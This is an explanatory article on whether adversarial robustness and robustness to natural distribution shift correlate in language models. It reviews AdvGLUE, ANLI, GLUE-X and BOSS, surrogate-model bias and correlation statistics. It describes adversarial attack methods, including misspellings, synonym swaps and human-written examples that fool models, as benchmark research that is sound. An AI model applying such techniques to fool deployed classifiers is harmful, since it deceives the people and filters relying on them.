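# Whether adversarial robustness and natural-shift robustness correlate for language models

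## The two kinds of robustness and the question of correlation

In research on language models, robustness means how well a model performs when its inputs differ from its training examples. Researchers test two kinds of difference. One is a change made deliberately to fool the model. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) takes a positive film review, which says the "primitive force of this film seems to bubble up" from the combatants' collective memory, and changes "bubble" to "bybble". That one letter switches the answer of all three models attacked from positive to negative. An attack program picked the misspelling because it had this effect, and a human reader would barely notice it. The other is a natural difference in the kind of text. For example, a model trained on film reviews might be given a review from the Indian shopping site Flipkart, in which a customer complains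 that the "quality of cover is not upto mark" but adds that "the content in the book is really good". This review also has odd spelling, but nobody put it there to fool a model.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on inputs constructed or selected to make models fail. Natural-shift robustness, often called out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, is how well it performs on ordinary data from a source, domain or time other than that of its training data. Both differ from in-distribution accuracy, the usual benchmark figure, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The question of correlation is whether models with more of one kind of robustness also tend to have more of the other. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) surveyed both lines of work and called transfer between them "relatively under-explored".

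### Worst case and average

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, write the two kinds as two training goals. For adversarial robustness:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; \ell[f(x+\delta), y]$$

For natural-shift robustness:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}^e} \; \ell[f(x), y]$$

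Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and f(x) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ measures how wrong that answer is. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. 𝔼 stands for an average. The "min" at the front means that training should pick the model with the lowest value from a set H of possible models. Without the "min", each formula gives a score for a single model, which is what matters for testing.

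In the adversarial formula, δ is a change to the input (a perturbation) and ε is a limit on its size. For each review in the dataset D, the formula takes the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, then averages these losses over the reviews. In the natural-shift formula, e is an environment, meaning a source of data such as film reviews or product reviews, Q is a distribution over environments, and Dᵉ is the data from environment e. This formula averages the loss within each environment and then across environments, without searching for a worst case.

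One model can have a lower average error rate than another but a higher worst-case error rate. Suppose there are 100 reviews, each with twenty permissible spellings. Model A gets exactly one spelling of each review wrong. Model B gets every spelling of ten reviews wrong and makes no errors on the other ninety. Averaged over all spellings, A's error rate is 5% and B's is 10%. On the worst spelling of each review, A's error rate is 100% and B's is still 10%.

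The formulas also cover different data. The adversarial one stays close to the original data: a film review with "bybble" in it is still close to the original review. Worst-case loss can never be lower than ordinary in-distribution loss, because the permitted changes always include making no change at all. No similar mathematical relationship links worst-case loss on film reviews to average loss on product reviews, because no small change turns one kind of review into the other. Any correlation between the two kinds of robustness would therefore come from how models learn, since the definitions don't guarantee one.

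For text, both formulas are idealisations. The adversarial one comes from image recognition, where δ can be noise too faint to see, but nobody can add faint noise to a word. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that an attack on text must instead preserve the sentence's meaning, even though a reader can see the change. In some adversarial tests, people write new sentences rather than alter existing ones. For natural shift, nobody has a list of all possible environments to draw from, so in practice Q is the handful of suitably labelled datasets that the testers could find.

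### GLUE, and two ways to prepare a model for a test

Much of the evidence rests on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tasks that supplies training data and a held-out test for each. Six of its tasks matter most here:

| Task | Input | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative |
| MNLI | a premise and a hypothesis, from several genres | entailment, contradiction or neutral |
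| RTE | two passages based on news and Wikipedia text | entailment or not |
| QNLI | a question and a sentence | whether the sentence contains the answer |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not |
| MRPC | two sentences | paraphrase or not |

SST-2 is the sentiment task. MNLI and RTE are natural language inference tasks, where the model must judge whether one statement follows from another. For example, the premise that Severn told some visitors they were not welcome entails the hypothesis that Severn said people were not welcome. A hypothesis that he had greeted them warmly would be a contradiction, and one about his age would be neutral. QNLI converts question answering into the same kind of task. QQP and MRPC are paraphrase tasks, where a question about the best things in Hong Kong and one about the best thing in Hong Kong count as equivalent.

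Two later collections build on GLUE. *Adversarial GLUE* introduces AdvGLUE, which contains adversarial versions of five GLUE tasks, and *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides natural-shift tests for eight. Both keep GLUE's training data, so the two kinds of robustness can be compared in the same model. For example, a developer can train a model on SST-2's film reviews and test it on held-out SST-2 sentences, the altered sentences in AdvGLUE, and the IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews in GLUE-X. These GLUE-X reviews differ from the training data to varying degrees. IMDB's are also about films, but they are long and written by amateurs. ANLI, another adversarial collection, covers only natural language inference.

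A model that goes through this procedure is called fine-tuned. It first learns from a large amount of general text (pretraining), then trains on a task's labelled examples, of which SST-2 has 67,349. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models from 2018 and 2019, are normally fine-tuned before a GLUE test. A prompted model gets no such task-specific training. It receives the task as an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. In their ChatGPT study, Wang and colleagues used the prompt "Please classify the following sentence into either positive or negative", followed by a request for a one-word answer.

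Natural shift is easier to define for a fine-tuned model, because the source of the task's training data is known, than for a prompted model, where it often isn't. Yang and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to define natural shift for large models with undisclosed pretraining data. The ChatGPT study, which tested the version of 13 February 2023, tried to avoid this problem by using two datasets released in 2022, one of Flipkart reviews and one of medical diagnoses, because ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021. But Wang and colleagues concede that product reviews and medical text are both common on the internet, so neither dataset may have been much of a shift for ChatGPT. A prompted model also lacks a clear in-distribution accuracy to use as a baseline, because GLUE itself may have been in its training data.

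### The scores

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use it to define both kinds of robustness. They define robust accuracy as accuracy on test data from any distribution other than the training one, whether an attacker produced the data or it arose naturally. But accuracy is a reliable measure only if the labels are correct. In the ChatGPT study, one Flipkart review begins "worst product dont buy" but is labeled "positive". ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, both answered "negative", and both answers counted as errors.

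Papers often report adversarial results instead as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs on which the model errs, but the denominator varies between papers. If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 45 of those 90, the denominator could be either 90 or 100.

- Over the items the model first got right, the rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. This is what the formula in *Adversarial GLUE* is meant to express.
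- Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, divide successful attacks by the size of the whole test set, which gives 45%.
- Counting every error on the altered reviews, including the ten that were wrong from the start (and assuming they stay wrong), gives 55%.

The ChatGPT study gives the same formula for attack success rate as *Adversarial GLUE*, but its results look like plain error rates. It reports 39.9% for ChatGPT on AdvGLUE's 148 sentiment items, which matches 59 errors. ChatGPT's other AdvGLUE figures also match whole numbers of errors over the full test set. This is an inference from the published table; the paper doesn't state it. If the inference is right, 100 minus the attack success rate is accuracy, and ChatGPT's sentiment figure becomes 60.1%. Better models have lower attack success rates but higher accuracy, so if one test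 reports attack success rate and another reports accuracy, they will show a *negative* correlation even when they rank models identically, unless one scale is reversed.

Then there is the drop from in-distribution accuracy, which comes in two units. Yang and colleagues report it as a percentage of the starting score. The model ELECTRA-large averages 89.18 on the GLUE tests and 74.62 on GLUE-X, a loss of 14.56 points, or 16.33% of 89.18. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues report points: the same model goes from 93.16 to 41.69, a drop of 51.47. To compare the two one must first convert the second figure, which gives about 55%. (The starting scores differ partly because the averages cover different sets of tasks.)

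A model whose score drops less under shift can still score lower on the shifted data. On GLUE-X, T5-small loses 18.57% and BART-large loses 19.15%, so T5-small ranks one place higher by drop. But BART-large scores 70.38 on the shifted data, compared with 65.43 for T5-small. Robustness as defined above is the score on the hard data, and by that measure BART-large ranks fourth of the 19 models in the table and T5-small twelfth.

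### Three questions about correlation

"Do the two kinds of robustness correlate?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one of them doesn't settle the others.

One way to test for correlation is to rank a group of existing models by adversarial score and by natural-shift score, then compare the rankings. The rankings may match simply because larger models with more pretraining are better at everything. They would rank high on both even if coping with misspellings had nothing to do with coping with product reviews.

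In one sense of correlation, a model that is good at one kind of robustness does better on the other than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Researchers call this extra accuracy on shifted data *effective robustness*. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on held-out film reviews, 70, 75 and 80 on product reviews, and 30, 40 and 50 on an adversarial test. All three tests rank the models in the same order, but each product-review score is the in-distribution film-review score minus ten, so the adversarial score adds nothing to the prediction. It would add something if, of two models that scored 85 on film reviews, the one with the better adversarial score also did better on product reviews.

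*Does training that improves one improve the other?* Answering this means comparing a model with a changed version of itself, such as before and after its developers add misspelled reviews to the training data. Ranking a group of finished models can't answer it, because those models differ in size, design and pretraining all at once. Even if the models rank differently on the two tests, training that improves one kind of robustness could still improve the other, since a method might raise every model's scores on both tests without changing either ranking. Li and colleagues cite some studies in which a method aimed at one type of shift helped with another, and others in which it did harm.

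The distinction matters in practice because many people can run only one kind of test. For example, a shop that wants to sort its customers' reviews might have access to published AdvGLUE scores for five candidate models but have no labelled reviews of its own. If models rank similarly on both kinds of robustness, the shop can choose by AdvGLUE. If they do so only because both scores follow in-distribution accuracy, ordinary GLUE scores would work just as well. If the shop plans to train a model further, neither answer helps, because it needs to know whether improving one kind of robustness also improves the other. Even a perfect match in rankings would not tell the shop whether the best of the five is good enough, because rankings don't show how well each model performs.

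A platform that filters false news has the opposite gap. It has plenty of ordinary posts to test on, but its opponents will alter their text to get past the filter, and good attacks are hard to build. For most of the attack programs behind AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues had to discard more than 85% of the successful examples. If natural-shift scores don't predict adversarial ones, the platform's own tests will make the filter look safer than it is. The shop, by contrast, could reject a good model for failing on text that no customer would write. Li and colleagues warn that adversarial robustness may be a poor proxy for realistic use, but they make exceptions for systems whose errors would be devastating, systems used everywhere and in unforeseeable conditions, and systems with determined attackers.

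It can be hard to tell in advance which risk a system faces. Li and colleagues illustrate unforeseeable conditions with Facebook's translation system, which once translated an Arabic "good morning" as a call to attack. Police then arrested the user who had posted it. Li and colleagues offer this as a reason to test on rare and unnatural text. But "good morning" is a common phrase, and nobody was trying to fool the system, so a test on everyday Arabic posts would arguably have been more likely to catch the error.

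## How the test suites are built and which models they penalise

The way a test suite's examples were found affects both what the suite can catch and which models do badly on it. AdvGLUE and ANLI kept examples because particular models got them wrong, while GLUE-X mostly collected existing datasets. BOSS presents itself as a test of natural shift but also contains adversarial examples. A model can rank several places lower on an adversarial suite because a close relative of it was used to choose the examples.

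### AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is built from GLUE's development sets, which are labelled examples for checking a model rather than training it. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues took the full sets for SST-2 and RTE, sampled 1,000 examples from each larger task, and applied 14 attack methods.

Five of the methods change words. TextBugger finds the words that most affect a model's answer and misspells them, for instance by adding a space or replacing the letter "o" with a zero. TextFooler swaps such words for near-synonyms. BERT-ATTACK takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for a blanked-out word, and SememePSO takes them from HowNet, a database of word meanings. CompAttack, which produced "bybble", combines these techniques.

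Another five methods work on whole sentences. Three change the grammatical structure, and two add irrelevant text such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other four are collections of examples that people wrote or produced from templates. Models wrongly labelled one of these examples, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", as "negative".

An attack program must test misspellings on a model, called the surrogate, to find ones that work. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates, all fine-tuned on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the successful attacks in three steps.

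1. An example that fooled one surrogate stayed only if it also fooled the other two.
2. Word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed were out. The "bybble" sentence has 18 words, so an attack could change at most two of them. In a sentence of six words or fewer it could change none. For grammatical rewrites, Wang and colleagues instead kept the versions that scored as closest in meaning to the original.
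3. Five annotators labelled each remaining example. It stayed only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one. To qualify, annotators had to get 85% of a practice batch right.

Wang and colleagues did not apply these steps to the irrelevant-text and hand-made examples, which they considered valid by definition or already checked by people. By the published counts, these examples make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples, or about 35%. The test set is private, and developers must upload a model to get a score. Wang and colleagues published a separate, smaller development set, which includes the 148 sentiment items that the ChatGPT study used.

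### What the 90% rejection rate means

Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators too, but their step-by-step figures support only a weaker claim. The table shows what happened to every 100 successful word-level attacks.

| Task | Didn't fool all three surrogates | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed on another label | Kept |
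|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The two automatic filters removed between 77 and 85 of every 100 examples, and the annotators removed only 10 to 14. An example that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa was removed for being too specific to one model, even though its label may have been correct. The 90% figure is therefore a rejection rate, and the share of invalid examples could be much lower.

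Annotators still rejected a large share of the word-level examples that reached them, ranging across tasks from 53% for SST-2 to 71% for MNLI (calculated from the same figures). These examples had at most 15% of their words changed, which should have helped them keep their meaning. But they had also fooled all three surrogate models, which can happen when an edit changes the meaning so that the models' new answer is correct. The rejection rate among all raw attacks could therefore be higher or lower.

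An uncurated attack success rate does not measure how often a model is wrong. TextFooler succeeded on 95.4% of the SST-2 reviews it attacked, but the figure fell to 9.0% after curation. The first figure includes many examples whose labels people dispute, and the second leaves out valid examples that did not transfer between surrogates, so the share of reviews on which TextFooler caused a surrogate to make a real error lies somewhere between them.

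### ANLI

A test suite can use people instead of programs to attack a model. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to write natural language inference examples that would fool a model. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model gave each label. If the attempt had failed, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

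One passage from the third round describes a goose that ran onto the field during a rugby match while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral". The writer guessed that the word "believed" had made the statement look ambiguous.

Two other people then checked each example that had fooled the model. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie, and if the writer and the verifiers still disagreed, the example was out. The test sets contain only examples that passed this check and that the model had got wrong. Nie and colleagues ran the procedure three times, with a stronger model each time:

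| Round | Model that writers had to fool | Its training data | Source of the passages | Verified errors, as a share of all examples written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models | the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models | the same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to text | 8.6% |

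SNLI is an older inference dataset with photo captions as premises, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset. In rounds 2 and 3, the system picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The models differed only in their random training seeds, so writers could still exploit whatever RoBERTa models have in common.

The people who wrote ANLI's examples seem to have adapted to the model they faced. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) says they explored widely at first and then converged on the types of reasoning that a particular model found hard. When Nie and colleagues analysed 500 examples from each round, 38% of those from the first round depended on numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates. By the third round, after the models had trained on earlier examples, the share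 was 10% according to their table (their text gives 17%). Examples that depended on word meaning or wordplay became more common. Each round of ANLI therefore partly records what one kind of model was bad at in 2019.

### GLUE-X

GLUE-X needed no attacks. Yang and colleagues looked for datasets from other sources with the same kind of label as each GLUE task:

| Training data | Test sets from other sources |
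|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart |
| MNLI (inference) | MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, SICK |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | NewsQA |
| RTE (entailment) | SciTail, HANS |
| QQP (paraphrase) | MRPC, Twitter |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | QQP, Twitter |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | Grammar Test |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | SICK |

Yang and colleagues had to convert some datasets. They turned NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, into question-sentence pairs, and they rounded SICK's similarity scores to whole numbers. SICK also has inference labels, so it serves two tasks. This is presumably why they count 15 test sets when the table has only 14 different names. QQP and MRPC each serve as the other's test set. The datasets range from about 4,000 items in MRPC to 4 million in Amazon.

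Nearly all of these sets were assembled without selecting items that a model got wrong, so GLUE-X has no surrogate and no model starts at a disadvantage for that reason. But while Wang and colleagues filtered their labels by vote, Yang and colleagues did not. They showed hired annotators a few examples from the original GLUE task and had them label 1,000 items from each new set. The annotators averaged 81.3%, and the best model averaged 74.6%. Some of the score a model loses on GLUE-X may come from labels that careful readers would also dispute.

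### BOSS

Test data from a different source isn't always harder for a model. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a T5-large model on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDB's film reviews. They criticise earlier suites, including GLUE-X, for choosing datasets by popularity. SST and IMDB, a common pairing that GLUE-X also uses, both consist of film reviews. To measure how similar two datasets were, Yuan and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists within each dataset, and calculated how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction. SST and IMDB scored 84.6 out of 100, among the highest of any pair.

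BOSS, their replacement, has five tasks: sentiment, toxic comments, inference, finding names in text, and answering questions from a passage. Each has one training set and three test sets, which Yuan and colleagues chose by three rules:

- The training set should be large and varied.
- Test sets should come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training set.
- Among the remaining candidates, the dataset on which a trained model's score falls furthest gets priority.

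The sentiment suite uses Amazon reviews for training. It tests on DynaSent (where T5-large scored 47.4%), SemEval's tweets (49.9%) and SST's film reviews (75.2%), and leaves out IMDB, where the model scored 92.7%.

The third rule is a mild form of selection against a surrogate, which was T5-large for most tasks and a DeBERTa model for the name-finding task. If T5-large were unusually bad at one candidate dataset, the rule would favour that dataset and make BOSS look harder for T5 than for other models. The effect should be much smaller than in AdvGLUE or ANLI, because Yuan and colleagues chose among a handful of whole datasets and couldn't discard the individual items that T5 got right.

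### Where the categories overlap

Sorting the test sets by how people made them gives a different picture from sorting them by the name of the suite:

| How the set was made | Adversarial suites | GLUE-X | BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program altered existing text to fool a model | AdvGLUE's word and grammar attacks | none | AdvCivil |
| People wrote examples to fool a model | ANLI (AdvGLUE includes some of it) | none | ANLI, AdversarialQA, part of DynaSent |
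| People or templates aimed at a known weakness | AdvGLUE's CheckList, StressTest and AdvSQuAD items | HANS | none |
| A language model generated the text | none | none | WANLI, ToxiGen |
| People collected ordinary data from another source | none | all sets except HANS | SemEval, SST, Implicit Hate, ContractNLI, CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT, NewsQA, SearchQA |

HANS is the exception in GLUE-X because its sentence pairs were designed to reveal a flaw in models rather than collected from another website. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built it for a 2019 paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, to expose models that answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. Yang and colleagues distinguish GLUE-X from AdvGLUE and ANLI because the examples in those suites were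 created to be difficult for current models, but that description fits HANS too. Unlike ANLI, which targets the mistakes of one model, HANS targets a habit that many models might have.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately mixed adversarial and natural test sets in BOSS. They wanted an adversarial dataset for each language understanding task, and four of their 15 "out-of-distribution" test sets are adversarial. They found none for toxic comments, so they made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from their training source, Civil Comments. Three annotators then removed the examples that no longer made sense or no longer matched their labels. DynaSent itself combines natural and adversarial examples, since its builders first picked out naturally difficult sentences from existing datasets and then had people write new ones to fool a model.

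AdvCivil breaks BOSS's own rule that sources should be dissimilar, since its similarity to Civil Comments is 95.2 out of 100. Yuan and colleagues dropped two other datasets of toxic comments for being too similar, at 79.6 and 76.2, but kept AdvCivil because its similarity was a natural result of how they had made it. They made the same exception for AdversarialQA, which has a similarity of 96.3 to its training source. This is reasonable if the aim is a hard test, but these two sets involve hardly any change of source, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary text from elsewhere.

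ANLI has the opposite complication. For a model trained on MNLI, it brings a change of source on top of the attack. Most of its passages come from Wikipedia and average 54 words, compared with 19 for MNLI's premises, and the two datasets have a similarity of only 16.3. The figures in Nie and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each part matters. The BERT model in the first round scored 86.7% on MNLI. It agreed with the writers' labels on 70.3% of all the hypotheses they wrote, including the ones that failed to fool it. On the final test set it scored 0%. So the new passages, together with writers who were trying to trick it, cost about 16 points, and keeping only its errors cost the other 70. (The middle figure is rough, because nobody had verified all the labels at that stage.)

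Overlap like this can create a correlation even if the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. In a comparison of models' AdvGLUE scores with their BOSS averages, ANLI would contribute to both, since 193 of AdvGLUE's 1,864 MNLI items come from it. A fair comparison would remove ANLI from one of the two scores, and HANS and the other adversarial sets from the natural-shift average.

### Selecting examples against a surrogate

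Suppose models A and B both answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Someone builds a harder test by keeping only the 200 questions that A got wrong. A now scores 0%. B's score depends on how far its errors coincide with A's. If they are independent, B gets the usual 20% of the 200 questions wrong and scores 80%. If B shares half of A's errors, it gets 100 of the 200 wrong and scores 50%. In general:

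$$\text{B's score on the new test} = 1 - P(\text{B errs} \mid \text{A errs})$$

B's accuracy on the other 800 questions doesn't affect its score on the new test. A weaker model, C, that got only 70% of the original questions right but makes errors independent of A's would score 70% on the new test. If B shares half of A's errors, C beats it by 20 points, despite being worse on the full set of questions. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because some questions are hard for all models, but models with similar designs and pretraining probably share more errors than unrelated models do.

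In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected to adversarial test sets because they leave out questions that the surrogate model answered correctly. A model can therefore reach the top of the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the surrogate or by making different ones. Developers could even game the test by avoiding the surrogate's pretraining data, so that their model makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl add that the method can remove whole areas of language that the surrogate handles well, even though another model might not.

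ANLI's own results show the pattern. These two models had the same training data, SNLI and MNLI:

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa beats BERT on MNLI and by a wide margin on round 1, where BERT scores zero by design, but it falls behind BERT on rounds 2 and 3. Guessing would score about 33%. The models that the writers faced had extra training data that this RoBERTa lacked, so the penalty extends to models closely related to the ones used to build the test. With 1,000 test items, chance could explain the small gap on round 2, but it is a less likely explanation for the 6.7-point gap on round 3. Nie and colleagues concluded that BERT and RoBERTa have different weaknesses.

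### Testing the penalty with 18 models

Two surrogates are too few to establish a general rule. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested 18. They used a filtering algorithm, AFLite, which removes easy examples from an existing dataset in repeated rounds:

1. Partly train the surrogate on the task and use it to turn each example into a list of numbers.
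2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists.
3. Remove the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeat until few more go.

AFLite filters a dataset without altering or adding any text, so the remaining examples are ordinary data and only their selection is adversarial. Phang and colleagues studied 18 models, ranging from a tiny version of RoBERTa to large DeBERTa models. They applied AFLite to the test examples of four datasets, two for inference (MNLI and SNLI) and two for commonsense questions, once with each model as surrogate. They separately fine-tuned all 18 models in the usual way and tested each one on every filtered set.

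Filtering with stronger surrogate models left questions that were harder for all the models tested, which is what users of adversarial selection want. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest DeBERTa model.

But the rankings changed with the choice of surrogate. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with a strong surrogate greatly changed the order of the models. On the commonsense datasets, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of this is noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, close to guessing, a few questions can move a model several places.

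Their other main result is harder to explain by chance. When the surrogate and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in the ranking. This happened to all but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. Random noise should have moved at least some mid-ranked models up.

They also examined the individual labels that MNLI and SNLI record from five annotators for every test question. The stronger the surrogate, the less the annotators had agreed on the questions that survived. Comparisons between models then depend on the questions whose answers people dispute most. AdvGLUE is partly protected against this because it required at least four of five annotators to agree on each curated example, whereas MNLI and SNLI required only three.

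After training the models on SNLI and MNLI, Phang and colleagues also tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it. Because only two of their models had served as surrogates for ANLI or AdversarialQA, they drew no firm conclusion about human-written examples. The evidence for a surrogate penalty is strong for filtered datasets and suggestive for ANLI.

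### Does AdvGLUE escape the problem?

Wang and colleagues reply to Bowman and Dahl's objection in their paper. They argue that the first filter selects examples that reveal weaknesses different models share, because every curated example had to fool BERT, RoBERTa and the RoBERTa ensemble. As evidence they cite ELECTRA-large, which was not a surrogate and had different pretraining, yet averaged 41.7 on AdvGLUE, compared with 50.2 for RoBERTa-large. If the examples were mainly unfair to RoBERTa, RoBERTa-large should have scored lower than ELECTRA-large.

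ELECTRA-large's average is lower than RoBERTa-large's because of two of the five tasks, MNLI and RTE. The two models are level on sentiment, and ELECTRA is ahead on QNLI and QQP. On those three tasks, the published scores average 56.0 for ELECTRA and 53.5 for RoBERTa. On RTE, which has two possible answers, ELECTRA scores 23%, far below chance. It clearly has a serious problem with inference examples of this kind, but that doesn't show that RoBERTa was tested fairly on the other three tasks.

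The three other models without a surrogate role, T5-large, ALBERT and DeBERTa, all average higher than RoBERTa-large. T5-large scores slightly lower than RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE (90.4 against 91.4) but 6.6 points higher on AdvGLUE. This could reflect a surrogate penalty, or T5 could simply be more robust, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

Requiring examples to fool all three surrogates makes them less specific to one model, but the three come from only two families, and two of them are RoBERTas. The filter also guarantees that every surrogate scores zero on the curated examples, which makes comparisons with other models unfair. Wang and colleagues reduced the unfairness by testing new copies of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned with different random seeds. The new RoBERTa-large scored between 50% and 60% on each of the five kinds of word-level attack, where the original surrogate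 scored zero. Much of what the attacks found was therefore specific to one training run. The new copy would still be penalised for weaknesses that RoBERTa models share with one another but not with other families.

A surrogate penalty distorts any comparison between AdvGLUE and GLUE-X because it lowers scores only on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa-large ranks third of 19 models on GLUE-X, so lowering its AdvGLUE score makes the two suites agree less. The penalty probably has the opposite effect for BERT-large, which already has the lowest ordinary GLUE score of the six models in AdvGLUE's main comparison that had no special robustness training. Lowering a weak model's score further makes the rankings look more alike. The net effect on a correlation therefore depends on which models are in the sample.

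This penalty applies mainly to models from 2018 to 2021. No one used a current model to select the examples in AdvGLUE or ANLI, so these suites don't put one current model at a disadvantage to another in this way. The problem would return if someone built a new adversarial suite using one of the models they wanted to rank.

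## How to measure whether one kind predicts the other

To find out whether adversarial scores predict natural-shift scores, a researcher tests the same models on both suites and calculates a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

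Here aᵢ is the adversarial score of model i, sᵢ is its natural-shift score, and the bars mark averages over all the models. A model that is above average on both tests, or below average on both, pushes r up. Spearman's rho compares only the ranks. If no two models tie, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The two coefficients can disagree badly, as with these five invented models:

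| Model | Adversarial accuracy | Natural-shift accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 64 |
| B | 32 | 63 |
| C | 34 | 62 |
| D | 36 | 61 |
| E | 70 | 85 |

Pearson's r is 0.97 because E is far ahead on both tests. Spearman's rho is 0 because the other four models rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests, a reversal that Pearson's r hides. But Spearman's rho ignores the size of the gaps, so a one-point difference between C and D, which may be luck, counts as much as E's lead of 21 points or more. Both are therefore worth calculating. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used Spearman's rho to check that a few outlying models had not produced their Pearson results.

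### Correcting for general ability

Partial correlation helps to show whether two tests agree only because some models are better at everything. It estimates how much of the correlation is left once in-distribution accuracy is held constant:

$$r_{AS \cdot I} = \frac{r_{AS} - r_{AI}\, r_{SI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{SI}^2)}}$$

Suppose adversarial and natural-shift scores correlate at 0.8 across models, and each correlates at 0.9 with in-distribution accuracy. The partial correlation between the two scores, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is then (0.80 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.01/0.19, or about −0.05. Among models with equal in-distribution accuracy, the adversarial score would barely help predict the natural-shift score.

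The partial correlation is sensitive to small errors, though. It would be 0.28 if the correlations with in-distribution accuracy were 0.85 instead of 0.9, and a dozen models are too few to distinguish those two values. In-distribution accuracy is also an imperfect measure of general ability, so controlling for it may remove only part of the confound.

Another option is to compare only models with the same in-distribution accuracy. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) did this to test whether models that need fewer training examples also do better on shifted data. Larger pretrained models needed fewer examples, and they were also more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but not in natural language inference or question answering. A correlation averaged over several GLUE tasks could hide such a difference between tasks.

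### Effective robustness

Effective robustness applies the same correction to a single model. Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it in 2020 for models that label photographs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Test many ordinary models, meaning ones whose developers used no special method to make them robust, on both the standard test set and the shifted one. Taori and colleagues had 78.
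2. Convert each accuracy p to a logit, ln(p/(1 - p)), and fit a straight line through the models.
3. For the model of interest, use the line to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy.
4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

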